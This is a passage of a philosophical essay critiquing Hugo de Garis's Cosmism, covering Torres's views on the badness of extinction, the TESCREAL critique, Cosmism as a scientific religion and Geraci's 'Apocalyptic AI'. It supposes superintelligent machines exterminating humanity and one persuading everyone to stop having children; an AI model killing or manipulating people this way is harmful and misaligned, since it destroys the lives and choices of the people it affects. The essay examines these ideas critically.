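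### What would be bad about extinction?

Émile Torres, an American philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, has tried to classify the possible answers. In *Human Extinction* (2024), Torres distinguishes the process of dying out from the state of a world without people. In 2025, Torres applied this distinction to superintelligence and compared three positions. In all three, it would be terrible for a machine to kill everyone, but for different reasons.

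People who hold an equivalence view think extinction is bad only because of the dying it involves. Those who hold a further-loss view also count everything that would never happen afterwards, such as future happiness and the completion of unfinished science. Pro-extinctionists think a world without people would be better, usually because it would contain less suffering. The difference between these views is clearest if the machine never kills anyone. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everybody, by argument alone, to stop having children, so the last people die about 120 years later.

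| Position | A machine kills everyone | A machine persuades everyone to have no children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
| Further loss | Terrible, and far worse because of what is lost afterwards | Very bad |
| Pro-extinction | Terrible for most of its defenders, though the empty world is an improvement | Good |

De Garis doesn't fit neatly into any row. He isn't a pro-extinctionist in the usual sense, because he doesn't think the world would be better merely for having no people in it. He is closest to the further-loss view, since he most regrets that something might never exist. But a further-loss theorist such as Parfit thinks extinction causes the loss, whereas for de Garis, artilects could exterminate humanity and go on to achieve everything he hopes for. He would presumably rank that outcome above a world of contented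 people who never build an artilect.

Torres complains that some writers hide this ranking in their definitions. Nick Bostrom has defined "humanity" as intelligent life that originates on earth. The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to cover any descendants of comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. By either definition, artilects might kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing "human extinction". People who want to preserve our species and people who want to replace it can then both say that humanity must survive. The broad definitions have an innocent use, because they avoid calling it a catastrophe if people slowly evolve into something else, but they also make it easy to overlook eight billion deaths. De Garis never obscures these deaths, since he uses the words "exterminate" and "speciecide".

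Torres holds a qualified equivalence view. On that view, as on a strict person-affecting one, nothing is lost if artilects are never built, so the only remaining concern is the danger to living people. Torres is also sceptical of the arguments that superintelligence would kill everyone, so on this account neither side of the dilemma has much force.

Torres adds a harm that de Garis's premises leave out. People who know that their species is about to end may suffer in a way that the victims of ordinary disasters don't, because they can't take comfort in the thought that others will carry on. De Garis expects decades in which the public watches machines catch up with it and wonders whether it will be exterminated. That fear would count against building artilects even if they turned out to be harmless.

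A Cosmist can reply to the equivalence view that if only the dying matters, Moravec's future is not wrong, provided that people fade away willingly and without pain. Many of Torres's readers would presumably find this hard to accept, and Torres admits to some sympathy with further-loss views, including one called "humanism". But those views count losses that have no victim, and the Cosmist will want to count the absence of artilects as one of them.

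Torres also criticizes the origins of these ideas. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru grouped Cosmism with transhumanism, longtermism and four other movements, and traced them back to eugenics. Ozy Brennan answered in the magazine *Asterisk* that the label lumps together people who disagree with one another. They certainly disagree about whether to build godlike machines, since some longtermists want governments to ban superintelligence for the sake of future generations. A movement's ancestry may be a good reason to be more suspicious of its arguments, but it can't show which of them are wrong.

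### A religion for scientists

The origin of de Garis's view is a reason to be suspicious of it, since he says openly that Cosmism is his religion. In the manuscript, he writes that he regards traditional religions with the "cynical disdain of a scientist". Among other things, he can't believe in virgin births, miracles or a world made in six days. But he notes that virtually every culture has invented gods, and infers that the hunger for religion is very strong. He feels it too, and more so as he gets older. Several of his friends had died, as had his second wife, of lung cancer at 62. He was deeply moved on the day he realized that Cosmism could be a "scientific religion".

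This is reasonable as a prediction. Many scientists may have religious longings and no religion they can accept, and some of them may be drawn to building artilects. It is less convincing as a reason to build them, because de Garis describes other ways to satisfy the same longing that don't put anyone in danger. He imagines sitting in his living room and zooming in on a three-dimensional image of the Andromeda galaxy until he sees a couple having a picnic, and then their cells, atoms and quarks. He gets a similar joy from quantum mechanics.

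He also wants to leave a mark after his death, as the pharaohs did, and says an artilect would be "a magnificent pyramid". The comparison is unflattering, because the pharaohs made other people build theirs.

Ten years later, in *From cosmism to deism*, de Garis (2011) connected artilects with the older idea of a creator. He distinguishes theism, belief in a god who cares about individual people, from deism, belief in a designer who made the universe but may not care about them. He finds theism ridiculous. By his estimate, 200 to 300 million people died in the wars, purges and genocides of the 20th century, and presumably millions of them believed that a god was looking after them. He also points out that humans have existed for about a thousandth of one per cent of the universe's history, which is odd if the universe was made for them.

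De Garis begins his case for deism by suggesting that artilects might be able to build universes, because Alan Guth, a physicist at MIT, has already worked out how to create a small one. Many stars are billions of years older than the sun, so other civilizations may have built artilects long ago. Perhaps an artilect in an earlier universe designed ours. De Garis imagines a "tree of universes" that branches whenever an artilect makes a new one, and he wants a science of "hyper-physics" to study it.

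Several of these steps are shaky. In their 1987 paper "An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory", Guth and Edward Farhi found that, under Einstein's theory without quantum effects, the new universe would have to start from a singularity, which nobody knows how to produce. De Garis also says that the rise of Cosmism makes a deity more plausible. The spread of an ideology isn't evidence for a deity, though an artilect that built a universe would be.

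De Garis adds the familiar argument that the constants of physics are so finely tuned for life that somebody probably chose them. But an artilect has to come from a civilization that evolved in a universe already suitable for life, so an artilect can't have designed the first universe. De Garis knows that the question of who made the maker remains, and thinks science should welcome it as a new field to explore. That may be a healthy attitude, but it leaves the tuning of the first universe unexplained.

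If he were right about the tree, the Cosmists would have more to gain, since a ban on artilects might prevent whole universes from existing. But de Garis's argument against theism weakens this case for building artilects. He thinks the maker of our universe, if there was one, let hundreds of millions of people die violently in a single century. A new universe might contain as much misery as ours, and the artilect that made it might care as little.

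### Does "god" add a reason?

De Garis uses the word "god" to mean something with enormous intelligence, power and long life, and in the 2011 essay also the ability to make universes. He never uses it to imply goodness. So a Cosmist who says that people should build artilects because they would be gods has only repeated that they would be very powerful, and power alone doesn't oblige anyone to obey them.

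Believers usually worship God because they think that he is good, or that they owe him gratitude for making them. An artilect might not be good, and it would owe any gratitude to the people who made it. Judaism, Christianity and Islam also forbid worshipping things that people have made. A religious reader who takes the word "god" seriously may therefore be more likely to oppose the project than an atheist who takes it as a metaphor.

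People can also worship a machine that doesn't deserve it. The University of Chicago Divinity School's *Deus ex Machina* describes Way of the Future, a religious organization that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded in 2015 to promote "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". The piece compares his project with E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), whose characters live underground and depend on a vast machine for food, music and company. They come to revere its instruction manual and invent rituals to praise the machine, although it isn't conscious.

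De Garis would answer that awe is a response to something real, and sometimes it is. People feel it in front of mountains and galaxies that deserve their attention, but witnesses also felt it at the first atomic explosion. Awe shows that something is very large or strange, and people still have to find out whether it is good.

### The artilect war as an apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks the resemblance to religion goes much deeper than the word "god". He calls the forecasts of Moravec, Kurzweil and others "Apocalyptic AI" and counts de Garis among their supporters. In early Jewish and Christian apocalypses, God soon defeats the evil that makes good people suffer and establishes a perfect new kingdom. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) picks out three elements of these stories: believers feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect purified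 bodies so that they can live in it.

De Garis's Cosmists clearly have the first element. They complain that human brains are puny and that people die after only eighty years on a planet he calls a prison. They also have a version of the second, because artilects would explore and understand the universe. The third fits only the Cyborgs, who hope to become gods themselves. An ordinary Cosmist is never resurrected or transformed, but dies, perhaps killed by the artilect he worshipped, and takes comfort in knowing that it exists.

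De Garis's war only partly fits the usual pattern of an apocalyptic prophecy. The Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse* describes the usual stages, which include a warning and then a period of trials such as famine and war. The trials usually leave only the worthy alive. De Garis issues a warning, but his war kills people on both sides regardless of what they deserve.

De Garis also doesn't promise that things will turn out well. In an extract from a later book, published by ThePrint, Geraci points out that Hollywood's "apocalyptic" films usually show only the end of the world, whereas a true apocalypse ends with a better world in which believers are no longer alienated. By that standard, Moravec's forecast is much more apocalyptic than de Garis's. De Garis expresses the longing and predicts the catastrophe, but he can't assure anyone of redemption, which may be why he is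 so much less cheerful than the others.

Geraci also compares Western forecasts with attitudes in Japan, where de Garis worked for several years. In Shinto, spiritual power can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured things, so a robot can be sacred without ruling anybody. When Japanese factories began to install robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for the machines. If religion affects how a society receives machines, the division into Cosmists and Terrans that de Garis expects may not happen in every country. Geraci says much more research is needed, and a few factory ceremonies don't show how anyone would react to a machine that could exterminate humanity.

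Even if Geraci is right about where the forecasts come from, they could still be true, and he doesn't claim otherwise. Johannes Kepler looked for mathematical laws in the movements of the planets partly because he believed God had designed the heavens. Astronomers accept his laws because they fit the observations. Geraci wants people to debate the religious claims openly because these books influence what governments and companies fund.

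A person's motive matters more when nobody can check their claim. Other people can test what de Garis says about chips and atoms, but not his claim that one artilect is worth a trillion trillion trillion people. For that they have to rely largely on his judgement, and he has said that he longs for the artilect and wants it as his monument, which is a good reason to discount the figure. The same caution applies to a Terran who is certain that artilects would be worthless because they believe God made only human beings in his image.

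A religious motive also doesn't entitle anyone to endanger other people. Courts in many countries allow an adult Jehovah's Witness to refuse a blood transfusion even if she will die without it, but they will order one for her young child, who can't make that choice. Similarly, a Cosmist may risk his own life to build a god, but the project would also endanger people who don't share his religion.
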